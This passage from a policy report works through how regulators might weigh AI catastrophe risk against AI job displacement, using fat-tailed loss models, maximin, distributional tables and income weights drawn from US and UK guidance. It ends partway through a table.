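P(loss > x) = 0.01 × ($1 trillion ÷ x)^a

The exponent a controls how quickly extreme losses become rare. If a is 2, a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely, and extreme losses add little to the expected loss. If a is 1, a loss twice as large is half as likely. Each doubling then adds the same amount to the expected loss, which has no limit because the doublings never end. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

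In practice nobody can lose more than everything, so the dollar loss must stop somewhere. The economist Martin Weitzman found a way for the problem to survive this limit, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Weitzman looked at the value of an extra dollar to people after a disaster, which in the model is proportional to

consumption^(−η)

where η is the elasticity of marginal utility. If η is 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them, and as consumption approaches zero this value grows without limit. If each further halving is no more than four times as rare as the one before, the expected value of a dollar saved for the future is infinite. A society that took this literally would give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst future.

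The fat tail in Weitzman's model comes from a lack of data. If people knew exactly how much economic growth varied, and it followed the usual bell curve, collapses would be rare enough for the expected value to be finite. But they have to estimate the variation from a limited number of years, so they can't rule out that it is much greater than it has looked. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails, and the expected value becomes infinite for any positive η. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. It seems to fit AI at least as well as climate change, since there are no past AI catastrophes to estimate from.

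William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing distributions, but the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of a dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus found the second condition hard to believe because it means society would pay an unlimited amount to remove even a minuscule chance of losing all consumption, which is not how people behave. He also argued that governments can learn about climate change and correct course before the worst happens. That argument is weaker for AI, where a catastrophe might come with little warning.

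Weitzman accepted that the loss needs some bound, and suggested basing it on something like the value of a statistical life. An ordinary impact analysis already has such a bound. At $12 million each, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3,960 trillion, and the deaths of everyone in the world about $97,000 trillion. The table applies these limits to the formula above.

| A loss twice as large is | Expected loss with no bound | Bound: all Americans die | Bound: everyone dies |
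|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as likely (a = 2) | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Half as likely (a = 1) | Infinite | $93 billion | $125 billion |
| 71 percent as likely (a = 0.5) | Infinite | $1.2 trillion | $6.2 trillion |

A bound on losses makes the expected loss finite, but if the tail is fat enough, the expected loss depends heavily on the bound. In the bottom row, for example, counting people abroad multiplies the expected loss by five. The tail exponent matters even more, and nobody has the data to tell whether it is 1 or 0.5 for AI.

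Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, objected that OMB's draft revision of Circular A-4 largely confined its advice on model uncertainty to a footnote. They asked for instructions on catastrophic risks in particular. The 2003 text does not fill this gap, so an analyst would do well to show results for more than one tail, as in the table, instead of a single expected loss.

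### Choosing the least bad worst case

Some people would drop probabilities altogether. Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

Suppose a government can afford either a labour rule or a safety rule, but not both. The worst outcome under the labour rule is the death of 183 million people, while the worst under the safety rule is that a million workers lose $100,000 each. Under maximin, the government would choose the safety rule even if the chance of the catastrophe were one in a trillion, which would make its expected cost $2,200.

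Sunstein thinks this is generally a terrible way to regulate, but in a 2020 article, *Maximin*, describes four situations in which it may be attractive:

- The worst outcomes are very bad and fairly likely.
- They are very unlikely, but so bad that their expected cost still justifies preventing them.
- The distribution has a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight.

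In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same thing, so maximin adds nothing. It could change a decision in the other two. Even then, Sunstein hesitates to apply it if preventing the worst outcome would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. New technologies can also have a small or unknown chance of an extraordinarily good result, which Sunstein calls a "miracle", and looking only at worst cases ignores that chance.

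AI probably does not meet the fourth condition when an analyst only has to rank the two harms. An analyst who is confident that the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 22,000 can rank them without knowing whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. Ignorance is a more serious problem when judging a particular rule, because the rule might not reduce the risk at all, or might even increase it.

A deeper objection is that every option carries risks, a point Sunstein has made for years against strong forms of the precautionary principle. A rule that slows AI may delay vaccines or defences against an engineered pandemic. Suppose those defences would remove a 1-in-20,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 183 million Americans. A safety rule that blocked them but removed an equal chance of an equally deadly AI catastrophe would save no lives on average. Maximin cannot settle this choice, because the worst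 outcome is the same with or without the rule.

Precaution may still be worthwhile despite this objection. Not every delay blocks a vaccine, and an analyst can check whether a rule exempts medical research or covers only the few most capable models. A government can also lift a delay after a year if the danger turns out to be small, but it cannot undo an extinction. Winter and colleagues wanted OMB to explain how to value keeping such options open. That value is a reason to prefer a temporary rule with a review date over a permanent ban or no rule, if the delay produces information about the risk.

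### Whether governments should regulate for this risk at all

The law professor John McGinnis opposes regulating AI in *Accelerating AI* (2010) and *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). He thinks that people who fear a hostile AI are projecting human psychology onto machines, which need not share the human desire for power. His more practical argument is that no country could verify that its rivals had stopped developing advanced AI, and each would fear the military consequences of falling behind. Restrictions in law-abiding countries would then mainly help less careful developers elsewhere. McGinnis would rather have governments fund research into safe AI, and he expects better AI to help people foresee and prevent other disasters.

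The main worry today is that a system might cause great harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal, even if it has no desire for power. The point about psychology does not address this. The enforcement argument is stronger, though weaker than it was in 2010, because developers now train the most capable models in very large data centres, which governments can inspect, using specialised chips from a few suppliers. Copying a finished model is still much harder to detect than training one.

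If McGinnis is right, a break-even analysis should use a smaller figure for the share of the risk that a rule would remove. That share may be close to zero if development moves abroad, in which case the $10 billion rule fails the test whatever the chance of catastrophe. An analyst should therefore estimate a rule's effect twice, once as a national rule and once under an international agreement.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use international law to reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that the risk of extinction from AI is not zero, even though scientists disagree about its size. They argue that the precautionary principle, under which scientific doubt is no excuse for delay, is a general principle of international law. Together with the human right to life, they say, it obliges states to regulate AI's development. In their view, existing measures,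 including the EU's AI Act, do not directly address extinction.

Druzin and colleagues' argument partly answers McGinnis, because a duty that binds every state is also a basis for asking rivals to accept the same limits. It does not solve the problem of verification, and they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. A premise that the risk is merely above zero is too weak to guide spending, since a one-in-a-trillion chance would satisfy it.

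A government that accepts the duty still has to decide how much to spend and on what. It could compare a licensing rule with the research funding that McGinnis prefers by calculating how much each would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. A $10 billion licensing rule would have to lower the chance of the catastrophe ten times as much as a $1 billion research programme. The government would then need evidence about which is more likely to achieve its required reduction.

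## Showing who bears each harm without weighting it

The break-even calculations count a dollar the same whoever loses it. An equity analysis adds a table showing which groups gain and lose. *Principles for Analyzing Distribution in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Williams and Broughel, 2015) advises agencies to keep this table separate from the cost-benefit totals.

### Building the table

The analyst first chooses how to group people, usually by income. The 2003 Circular A-4 also mentions race, sex, industry and region, and the 2023 version also named occupation, according to McKenney's *Updating Circular A-4*. Grouping people by occupation would suit AI analyses, since displacement follows occupation more closely than income.

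The next step is to allocate every cost and benefit to a group. *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analyses*, by Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser, describes how to do this. For a safety rule, the analyst estimates how much the rule reduces the hazard, how much that lowers each group's risk, and how much the group's members value the lower risk. Costs are harder to trace. A company can pass the cost of complying to customers through higher prices or to workers through lower wages, or its owners can bear it through lower profits. The analyst then has to find out how much the people bearing the cost earn.

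Transfers belong in the table even though they cancel out in the total. Without them, the table would omit the households that gain and most of the workers' loss.

Finally, the analyst shows how well off each group was to begin with, usually by giving its gain or loss as a share of its income. A $1,000 loss is 2 percent of a $50,000 income but 0.5 percent of a $200,000 one.

Economists disagree about how to value safety for each group. Robinson and colleagues point out that the single VSL agencies use probably overstates what poorer people would pay for safety and understates what richer people would pay. Williams and Broughel give the example of a hypothetical pet food rule that would cost every owner $75 a year. Low-income owners would be willing to pay $50 for the safer food, middle-income owners $100 and high-income owners $150. The average benefit of $100 exceeds the cost, but low-income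 owners end up $25 worse off. Williams and Broughel accept using the average value for a group that pays none of the cost.

### The two cases by income group

Suppose the 330 million people in the worked cases form three equal groups, with typical incomes of $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. All the displaced workers are in the lowest-income group, and all the households that gain are in the highest-income group.

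| | Lower group | Middle group | Upper group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement: gain or loss | −$100 billion | 0 | +$70 billion | −$30 billion |
| Displacement: average per person | −$909 | 0 | +$636 | −$91 |
| Catastrophe: expected deaths | 3,056 | 3,056 | 3,056 | 9,167 |
| Catastrophe: expected cost, same VSL for everyone | −$36.7 billion | −$36.7 billion | −$36.7 billion | −$110 billion |
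| Catastrophe: expected cost, VSL in proportion to income | −$15.7 billion | −$31.4 billion | −$62.9 billion | −$110 billion |

The last row uses VSLs of about $5.1 million, $10.3 million and $20.6 million, which average $12 million. The same number of deaths then looks four times as costly in the upper group as in the lower one, so an analyst who varies the VSL should always report the number of deaths too.

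The choice of VSL can also change whether a safety rule seems to help the poor. Suppose a rule removes the whole risk and costs $60 billion, and everyone pays an equal share of $182 through higher prices. If the analysis uses the same VSL for everyone, the added safety is worth $333 to each person in the lower group, who comes out $151 ahead. If it uses the lower group's own VSL, the added safety is worth only $143 to each of them, which leaves them $39 worse off.

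*Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation* (Cecot and Hahn, 2022) describes Daniel Hemel's study of the American requirement for rear-view cameras. Hemel found that lower-income people gained on balance when he used an average value for safety, but lost when he adjusted that value for income.

Averages can hide a concentrated loss. The $909 in the table is the average of a $100,000 loss for one person in 110 and no loss for the others, so the table needs a separate row for displaced workers.

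### What governments have required

Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 lists "distributive impacts" and "equity" among the things agencies should consider. In Executive Order 12898, Clinton also told them to look for disproportionate harm to the health or environment of minority and low-income communities.

Joe Biden went further with Executive Order 13985, signed on his first day in office, which defined equity to include people in rural areas and persistent poverty as well as racial and other minorities. In 2023, his Executive Order 14094 called for regulatory analysis to recognise distributive impacts and equity where practicable and appropriate. OMB then drafted a new Circular A-4. Daniel Axelrad, a former EPA analyst writing for PRHE, a health research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, objected that the draft still left distributional analysis optional.

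Donald Trump revoked executive orders 13985 and 14094 on 20 January 2025 and Clinton's order 12898 the next day. Under the 2003 circular, an agency writing an AI rule should still describe who gains and who loses, but it has much less guidance on which groups to consider.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality when they make decisions. The duty covers characteristics such as age, disability, race and sex, but not income. A department could therefore meet it by reporting the age and sex of displaced workers without saying what they earned. A separate duty on socio-economic disadvantage is in force in Scotland and Wales.

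Canada uses Gender-based Analysis Plus, which covers gender and other characteristics, including income, age and disability. In 2018, cabinet directed departments to apply it to proposed regulations. For AI, it would probably draw attention to clerical work, where most employees are women. The Auditor General reported in 2022 that long-standing weaknesses in these analyses remained.

### How often agencies report who gains and loses

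Agencies have seldom produced a usable table of who bears each harm. In 2016, Robinson and colleagues reviewed the analyses of 24 American health and safety rules from the Obama years. Three, all for EPA air-pollution rules, showed how reductions in risk were split between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, but none showed which groups would bear the costs. Agencies often just stated that a rule would not harm the health of minorities, children or people on low incomes, which doesn't show whether those people would pay more than they gained.

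Cecot and Hahn examined 187 American analyses from October 2003 to January 2021. About a fifth quantified some benefits by group, and about a fifth quantified some costs by group, but the benefits were usually for demographic groups and the costs for small businesses and other industry groups. Only two gave the net benefits for a demographic group. The sample was favourable because it included only analyses that put a dollar value on at least some costs and some benefits, and most analyses do not. Cecot and Hahn found bigger differences between agencies than between presidents.

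Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026), in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, compared 907 analyses that the United States, Britain and the European Union produced between 2016 and 2020. Three of them calculated net benefits for a group. Two were American, and the third was a European analysis of limits on workers' exposure to carcinogens.

The researchers report that 9 percent of the American analyses discussed distribution at all, but that figure is probably too low because it divides 17 analyses by all 200 in the sample. They read only the 45 that they could find and that valued some costs and benefits, and 38 percent of those discussed distribution. Their finding that few analyses gave net figures is more reliable.

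Biden's orders changed the topics more than the arithmetic. Cecot and colleagues found eight distributional analyses among the 21 they read from fiscal years 2021 and 2022. Seven discussed environmental justice, but none calculated a group's net benefits. Revesz and Ünel, in *Just Regulation*, agree that Biden's efforts went beyond those of Clinton and Obama while rules still paid limited attention to distribution. (Revesz later ran OIRA under Biden.)

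### Missing data and a separate test for the poor

Part of the problem is technical. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, examine the data and modelling problems that the 2023 circular raised. They think agencies are most likely to improve if they work with the National Science Foundation on example analyses for different types of rule, which other analysts could copy.

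A model analysis for AI would have to trace where employers' savings go. In the displacement case, for example, if the $70 billion reached everyone equally through lower prices instead of going to the upper group, each group would receive $23.3 billion. The lower group's loss would shrink from $100 billion to $76.7 billion, while the net loss across all groups would stay at $30 billion.

Most of the same economists had written to OMB about the draft circular two years earlier. *Comment Letter* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2023) opposed income weights and asked for a single table of benefits, costs and transfers, with a heavily caveated side calculation for people on the lowest incomes. It suggested a standard threshold of twice the poverty level, counting in-kind benefits such as food stamps as income.

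That threshold could miss many people who lose their jobs to AI. In 2025 it would have been about $31,000 for a person living alone and $64,000 for a family of four. A clerk who lives alone and earns $50,000 would be above it until the layoff, so the clerk's loss might not appear in the calculation for the poor. The analyst has to say whether the groups are based on income before or after the job loss, and it makes sense to show both for displacement.

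*Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (Graham and Noe 2026) also recommends presenting a separate cost-benefit calculation for low-income people alongside the ordinary one. Graham and Noe both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, and they think the idea could appeal to administrations of either party. In the version of the displacement case that passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, with gains of $101 billion, the separate calculation would still show a loss of $100 billion for low-income people.

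In 2008, Graham proposed going further and making this a veto. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* quotes his proposal that a life-saving regulation should not go ahead unless it is neutral or "yields a net gain for the poor as a group". This could block the $60 billion safety rule described above. If the analyst used the lower group's own VSL, the rule would appear to cost that group $4.3 billion more than it was worth, even though it would prevent as many expected deaths there as among the rich. With a single VSL, it would pass easily. Because the result depends so much on one disputed assumption, the test is better used as information than as a veto.

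### How the table affects the ranking

An equity analysis does not change the ranking of the two harms, but readers of the table will probably notice displacement first, because one group loses heavily while another gains. The catastrophe has the same figure in every column, at least with a single VSL, so it looks like a problem with no particular victims.

The table doesn't show how much this difference should count. To put displacement first, an official would have to treat its unfairness as equivalent to a further $80 billion loss, the gap between the two totals. That is $80,000 for each displaced worker, on top of the $30,000 net loss already in the total. Publishing that figure would help, because people could then argue about whether it was reasonable.

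The choice of groups also affects what readers notice. If the lost jobs were spread across the country, displacement might look almost neutral in a table by region but severe in a table by occupation. An agency should therefore choose its groups before it sees the results, and use the same ones for both harms.

### Whether catastrophes affect everyone equally

Equal columns for the catastrophe are accurate only if it would kill at random, and past disasters have not done so. In England, the Office for National Statistics found that in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic the age-adjusted death rate in the most deprived areas was more than double that in the least deprived. Christopher Murray and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2006 that death rates in the 1918 influenza pandemic varied more than thirtyfold between countries, and that income explained much of the variation. They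 estimated that 96 percent of the deaths from a similar virus in 2004 would have been in developing countries. The economist Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that rich countries have about as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths from them.

The Black Death is closer in scale to the catastrophe case, since it killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. In a 2008 study, Sharon DeWitte and James Wood compared skeletons from a London plague cemetery with others from medieval Denmark. They concluded that the plague was more likely to kill people who were already frail, though frailty probably mattered less than it did for ordinary causes of death.

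Suppose the catastrophe killed 70 percent of the lower income group, 56 percent of the middle group and 41 percent of the upper group. The death toll would still be five-ninths of the population. With a single VSL, the expected cost would be $46 billion for the lower group and $27 billion for the upper group. The catastrophe would no longer look neutral across income groups, but the lower group's expected cost would still be less than half of the $100 billion that group loses from displacement.

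The possible gap in death rates between groups shrinks as an event becomes more deadly. If everyone dies, the death rate is 100 percent in every group. An analysis can therefore reasonably treat extinction as neutral between rich and poor, but not an event that kills 10 percent of people, because the dead could all be poor. Extinction would still affect age groups differently, because an American of 20 would lose about 60 years of life and one of 80 about nine.

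Who bears the harm also depends on the type of event. People with savings and jobs they can do from home would have a better chance of avoiding an engineered virus, or of coping with a long power failure after a cyberattack. Money might not help much against an AI system that killed people suddenly and everywhere. An analyst who cannot say which type of event is more likely could show one table with equal death rates and another with a gap like the one above.

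### Whether to stop at the table

Williams and Broughel think analysts should show who bears each harm and leave the weighting to others. In their view, any set of weights treats some citizens as more deserving than others, and officials who answer to the public should make that judgement. Like Cordes, Blomquist argues in *Advice on Guidance* that decision-makers should weigh efficiency and distribution themselves. The argument for leaving the weighting to officials is strong where voters disagree, as they surely do about how much a programmer's lost career matters compared with a tiny risk to everyone.

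Even an unweighted total is not neutral, because counting every dollar equally is an ethical judgement, as Williams and Broughel themselves say. An official who reads only the total accepts that judgement, perhaps without noticing. In Axelrad's example, a rule fails on net benefits because it costs industry $10 million and brings a low-income community $9 million in better health.

The main practical objection to these tables is that they rarely change anything. In *Distributional Consequences*, Revesz and Yi (2022) regard the long effort to make distributional analysis matter as a failure, and McKenney adds that OIRA has never seriously tried to require it. Supporters of income weights would include distributional effects in the total, where they are harder to ignore, and Equitable Growth (2025) argues that such weighting is now practical for many federal agencies.

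The evidence for this objection is weaker than it looks, because the studies above measured whether agencies produced the figures, not whether officials used them. Agencies have hardly ever given officials a complete table, so nobody really knows what would happen if they did. The two American analyses that reported net benefits for a group offer a small hint. Officials had those figures both times and made opposite decisions. One analysis supported a rule to reduce methane emissions from oil and gas wells on tribal lands, and the other supported withdrawing that rule.

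An agency could make a table harder to ignore by requiring the official who signs a rule to explain in writing why the losses in the table are acceptable. If the rule sped up AI adoption, the official would have to explain why a million workers should each lose $100,000.

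## Weighting gains and losses by income

An equity table leaves an official to judge how much worse a $1,000 loss is for a clerk than for an executive. Income weights quantify that difference and include it in the total. In the displacement case, weighting can raise the net loss from $30 billion to more than $150 billion or cut it to less than $10 billion, depending on what the workers earned.

### The American and British formulas

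The formula in OMB's 2023 guidance, which the Trump administration has since withdrawn, was

weight = (median income of the group ÷ median income of the country)^(−1.4)

A household with the median income has a weight of 1. The table uses a median of $75,000, close to the US figure for 2022, and includes a lower exponent for comparison.

| Household income | Weight with an exponent of 1.4 | Weight with an exponent of 1.0 |
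|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.66 | 3.00 |
| $50,000 | 1.76 | 1.50 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $100,000 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| $400,000 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| $1 million | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The 1.4 is OMB's estimate of the elasticity of marginal utility. It means that when a household's income rises by 1 percent, an extra dollar becomes about 1.4 percent less valuable to it. Doubling the household's income cuts the value of an extra dollar by 62 percent. If people with the same income get the same well-being from that income, the weighted total is the sum of everyone's changes in well-being, measured by what a dollar is worth to a median household.

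Britain has a similar formula in the Green Book, which HM Treasury tells departments to use for regulatory impact assessments as well as for spending. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the Treasury, describe the British weight as the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. Both incomes are "equivalised", or adjusted for household size and make-up.

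Freeman and Groom recommended lowering the exponent to 1.25. They also wanted departments to publish a weighted total beside the unweighted one whenever a measure affects groups very unequally, instead of treating it as optional. The University of York (2026) reports that in November ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, so an analyst should check the current exponent before using 1.3. Using 1.25 would make little difference here, reducing the net loss in the displacement case for workers who earned $50,000 from about $150 billion to about $145 billion.

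### Evidence for the exponent

Economists have several ways to estimate how fast the value of money falls as income rises. Freeman and Groom review the British estimates.

| Evidence | What economists observe | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How reported satisfaction rises with income | 1.3 |
| Tax schedules | How much more heavily the state taxes higher incomes | 1.5 |
| Saving | How far people shift spending between years when interest rates change | 1.6 |
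| Insurance | How much of their wealth people insure | 2.2 |
| The methods pooled | | 1.5 |

The tax estimate assumes that governments set taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of well-being. The elasticity then follows from two tax rates:

elasticity = ln(1 − marginal rate) ÷ ln(1 − average rate)

Tax rates of 40 percent on the last pound a person earns and 30 percent on their income overall imply an elasticity of marginal utility of about 1.4. Tax schedules also reflect lobbying, the need for revenue and worries about discouraging work, so the estimate is only a rough guide to what a society thinks is fair.

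Saving and insurance show how one person trades off good and bad years, or good and bad luck. An income weight compares different people, so Freeman and Groom give these two methods less influence. The life-satisfaction method comes closer to making that comparison, but it assumes that people use the survey scale in the same way. Viscusi, an economist who has spent decades estimating the VSL and who reviewed OMB's draft, distrusts such surveys for another reason. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), he notes that reported happiness is lowest in middle age, when people value their own safety most.

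Experts tend to give lower estimates when asked directly. In one survey of economists, the mean was 1.35 and the median was 1. Freeman and Groom settled on 1.25 as a compromise, and any value from 1 to 1.5 seems easy to defend. According to McKenney, OMB's draft figure of 1.4 was the mean of estimates from nine studies.

The same elasticity appears in discount rates, because people who expect to be richer later should value a later pound less. Until this autumn, the British rate of 3.5 percent was 1.5 percent plus the product of an elasticity of 1.0 and expected growth of 2 percent. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives the elasticity as 1.0, although the Treasury used 1.3 for income weights. Freeman and Groom accept that inequality between people differs from inequality between years, but recommend one number for both because it is simpler and easier to explain.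 The Treasury has since cut its headline rate to 3 percent, according to the University of York.

### The displacement case with weights

Under the American formula, the $70 billion gain to households with incomes of $200,000 always counts as $17.7 billion. The weight on the workers' loss depends on what they earned.

| Workers' income before displacement | Weighted loss | Weighted gain to others | Weighted net loss |
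|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | $100 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion |
| $50,000 | $176.4 billion | $17.7 billion | $158.7 billion |
| $100,000 | $66.8 billion | $17.7 billion | $49.1 billion |
| $200,000 | $25.3 billion | $17.7 billion | $7.6 billion |

When the affected workers earn $50,000, most of the increase comes from money that an unweighted analysis treats as a transfer. If $70 billion moves from these workers to households earning $200,000, the workers' loss counts as $123 billion and the households' gain as under $18 billion. The difference of about $106 billion is two-thirds of the weighted loss. The rest is the $30 billion that workers lose and nobody gains, multiplied by 1.76.

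If the displaced workers earn $200,000, they have the same weight as the households that gain, so the $70 billion cancels again. The remaining $30 billion loss counts for a quarter of its value, because the formula treats a dollar lost by a well-paid programmer as a fairly small loss of well-being. When the workers earn more than about $127,000, weighting makes the net loss from displacement smaller than the unweighted $30 billion.

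The weighted net loss from displacement exceeds the catastrophe's $110 billion if the displaced workers earned less than about $63,000. The evidence on past layoffs suggests that people who lose $100,000 would have earned between $35,000 and $94,000, which gives a weighted net loss of $273 billion at the lowest income and $55 billion at the highest. An analyst using weights to rank the two harms should therefore spend more effort on finding out who would lose their jobs than on refining the exponent.

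Averages can mislead here. Suppose half the workers earned $30,000 and half $70,000. Their average income is $50,000, but their average weight is 2.35, because the weight rises steeply at low incomes. The net loss is then about $218 billion instead of $159 billion. Freeman and Groom find the same problem in a model of British incomes. In the poorest fifth, individual weights average 4.1, while the official method, which uses the group's median income, gives 2.7. (Part of that gap arises because they compare people with the mean income of the country, which is higher than the median.)

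Who gains also matters. If the $70 billion reached median households through lower prices, it would keep its full value, and the net loss for workers earning $50,000 would be $106 billion. The catastrophe would then be the slightly larger harm.

### One large loss and many small ones

The weights above are correct only for small changes in income. When someone's income falls a lot, each dollar hurts more to lose than the one before, so the weight should rise with each dollar lost.

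If a worker's income drops from $50,000 to $25,000 for a year, the first dollar lost has a weight of 1.76 and the last a weight of 4.66. Summed over every dollar lost, the weighted loss is about $70,000. If 25 people with incomes of $50,000 lose $1,000 each instead, the same $25,000 counts as only about $45,000, because nobody's income falls far enough to change the weight much.

Displaced workers usually fall in between, since their losses are large but spread over many years. In the earlier example, a worker earning $50,000 has a pay loss that shrinks from 30 to 10 percent over twenty years. Letting the weight rise with the size of each year's loss increases this worker's average weight from 1.76 to about 2.0. If all the workers in the displacement case followed this pattern, the weighted net loss would be about $180 billion.

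The calculation becomes unstable at very low incomes. A one-year fall in income from $50,000 to $5,000 counts as a loss of about $333,000, and with an exponent of 1.4 the figure has no limit as income approaches zero. Most people with no earnings can still draw on savings, a spouse's pay or unemployment benefits. An analyst should therefore weight what the household can spend, not the worker's wage. Otherwise, a few people with no earnings could dominate the total.

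Weighting reduces the value of large gains for the same reason. If 100,000 households on $200,000 each gained $700,000 in one year, their combined gain of $70 billion would count as less than $6 billion. This could matter for AI if most of the savings from automation go to a small number of shareholders.

### Why deaths stayed unweighted

OMB told agencies not to apply the weights to deaths when they use a single VSL for everyone, because doing so would count income twice. Richer people will pay more for safety. Suppose willingness to pay rises by 1.4 percent for each 1 percent increase in income. If the VSL of a median household is $12 million, it would be about $6.8 million at an income of $50,000 and $47 million at $200,000. Multiplying each figure by its weight gives $12 million again, so a single VSL already reflects the weighting.

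On this reasoning, the estimate for the catastrophe case stays at $110 billion, while the estimate for the displacement case changes. Any extra deaths among displaced workers are still valued at $12 million each.

The draft lacked this exemption. Viscusi had objected that a single VSL already favours poorer people. If willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income, the average VSL is 1.9 times the figure for a worker at the 10th percentile of earnings and 1.4 times the figure for one at the 25th. Applying the weights as well would have valued a death at $56 million in a household on $25,000 and at $320,000 in a household on $1 million. To justify its cost, a $50 million safety programme would then have had to save one person in the first group or 156 in the second.

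Viscusi was not satisfied with OMB's solution either, because the two adjustments cancel only if the VSL rises by 1.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. Most American studies of wages and job risks find a much smaller rise of around 0.5 to 0.7 percent. A few find 1.4 or more, and agencies often assume 1.0 when they update the VSL for economic growth. The next table shows the weighted VSL under three of these values. Its last row applies them to the catastrophe case, with the population again split equally between the three incomes.

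| | VSL rises 1.4 percent | VSL rises 1.0 percent | VSL rises 0.6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 | $12.0 million | $14.1 million | $16.6 million |
| Income of $100,000 | $12.0 million | $10.7 million | $9.5 million |
| Income of $200,000 | $12.0 million | $8.1 million | $5.5 million |
| Catastrophe case in total | $110 billion | $101 billion | $97 billion |

Viscusi concludes that either the weights are too steep or OMB should have weighted deaths as well. The criticism of OMB's evidence seems right. A government could still defend a single VSL on the simpler ground that everyone's life should count equally, which is Viscusi's own view. But it would then be using one principle for money and another for deaths. For a catastrophe that kills people at all incomes, the dispute affects the total by little more than a tenth. It would matter much more for a safety rule that protected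 mainly rich or mainly poor people.

Exempting deaths from the income weights also makes the comparison depend on which income is used as the baseline. Freeman and Groom recommend comparing each person's income with the national mean instead of the median. In their model of British incomes, the mean is 20 percent higher than the median, and the same ratio in the United States would raise every weight by 29 percent. This normally doesn't change rankings, because every figure grows by the same proportion. But with deaths exempt, the displacement loss would grow from $159 billion to $205 billion while the catastrophe stayed at $110 billion. To keep the comparison fair, the analyst would also have to use the higher VSL of a person on the mean income.

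Income weights also apply to the cost of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a safety rule costs $60 billion and everyone in the three income groups pays an equal share. The weighted cost is $54 billion. If only households with incomes of $200,000 pay, such as those of AI company owners, the weighted cost is $15 billion. Weighting can therefore strengthen the case for a safety rule without changing the value assigned to each life.

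### Wasteful projects that pass

The economist Arnold Harberger made the best-known objection to income weights in *On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1978). He argued that weights large enough to change the result of an analysis would also justify projects that waste much of the money spent on them.

Freeman and Groom show how much waste each exponent allows, using the economist Arthur Okun's image of carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. If the giver is twice as rich as the recipient, then with an exponent of 1 the transfer still raises total well-being when up to 50 percent of the money leaks away. The limit rises to 58 percent with an exponent of 1.25 and 75 percent with 2. The income gap is wider in the displacement case. With an exponent of 1.4, a project could take $100 from a household on $200,000, deliver $15 to a worker on $50,000,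 and still pass the income-weighted test.

In Viscusi's example, a household with an income of $25,000 owns a house worth $25,000. With the American weights, the house counts as $116,400, so a government could justify spending nearly that much to save it from a flood. It would be better to let the house flood and pay the owner $70,700, which would leave both the owner and whoever was paying $45,700 better off.

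This is a good argument against spending $116,400 on the house, but the weights do not favour that spending if the analyst includes the payment among the alternatives. At a constant weight of 4.66, and with a median household paying, the $70,700 payment produces a weighted net benefit of about $258,000, while protecting the house at the highest acceptable cost produces none. The weights lead to the wrong choice when the agency can build a flood wall but has no power to send a cheque, which is common. Many economists therefore prefer to leave redistribution to taxes and benefits.

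A labour rule could waste money in the same way. If the workers earned $50,000 and median households paid, a rule that prevented the displacement case would pass a weighted test at any cost below $159 billion. Its unweighted benefit is $30 billion. An official who sees both totals can at least tell that most of the weighted value comes from who benefits, and ask whether there is a cheaper way to help them.

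Harberger later proposed a narrower approach in *Basic Needs versus Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1984). An analyst would add a premium when a project meets poor people's basic needs, such as food, health care and schooling, instead of weighting every dollar. For example, the analyst would add a premium to the loss of a displaced clerk who could no longer afford medical care, but would count only the lost pay of a programmer who took a lower-paid job. This probably fits many people's moral views better than a formula does, but it requires the analyst to decide which needs are basic and how large each premium should be.

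### Whether the exponent is arbitrary

OMB described several kinds of evidence for its estimate of 1.4 but did not show how it had combined them. Viscusi complains that no other researcher could reproduce the number. The omission could also have caused legal problems. The D.C. Circuit once overturned an Energy Department rule because OMB had not explained the discount rate behind it. McKenney, who supports the weights, expected particular trouble for rules whose benefits exceed their costs only when weighted. The Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that a regulation is not "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good, and opponents could cite the unweighted total as evidence that a rule fails this test.

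An analyst can deal with much of this by showing several exponents. The table gives the net loss in the displacement case.

| Exponent | Workers earned $50,000 | Workers earned $100,000 | Workers earned $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
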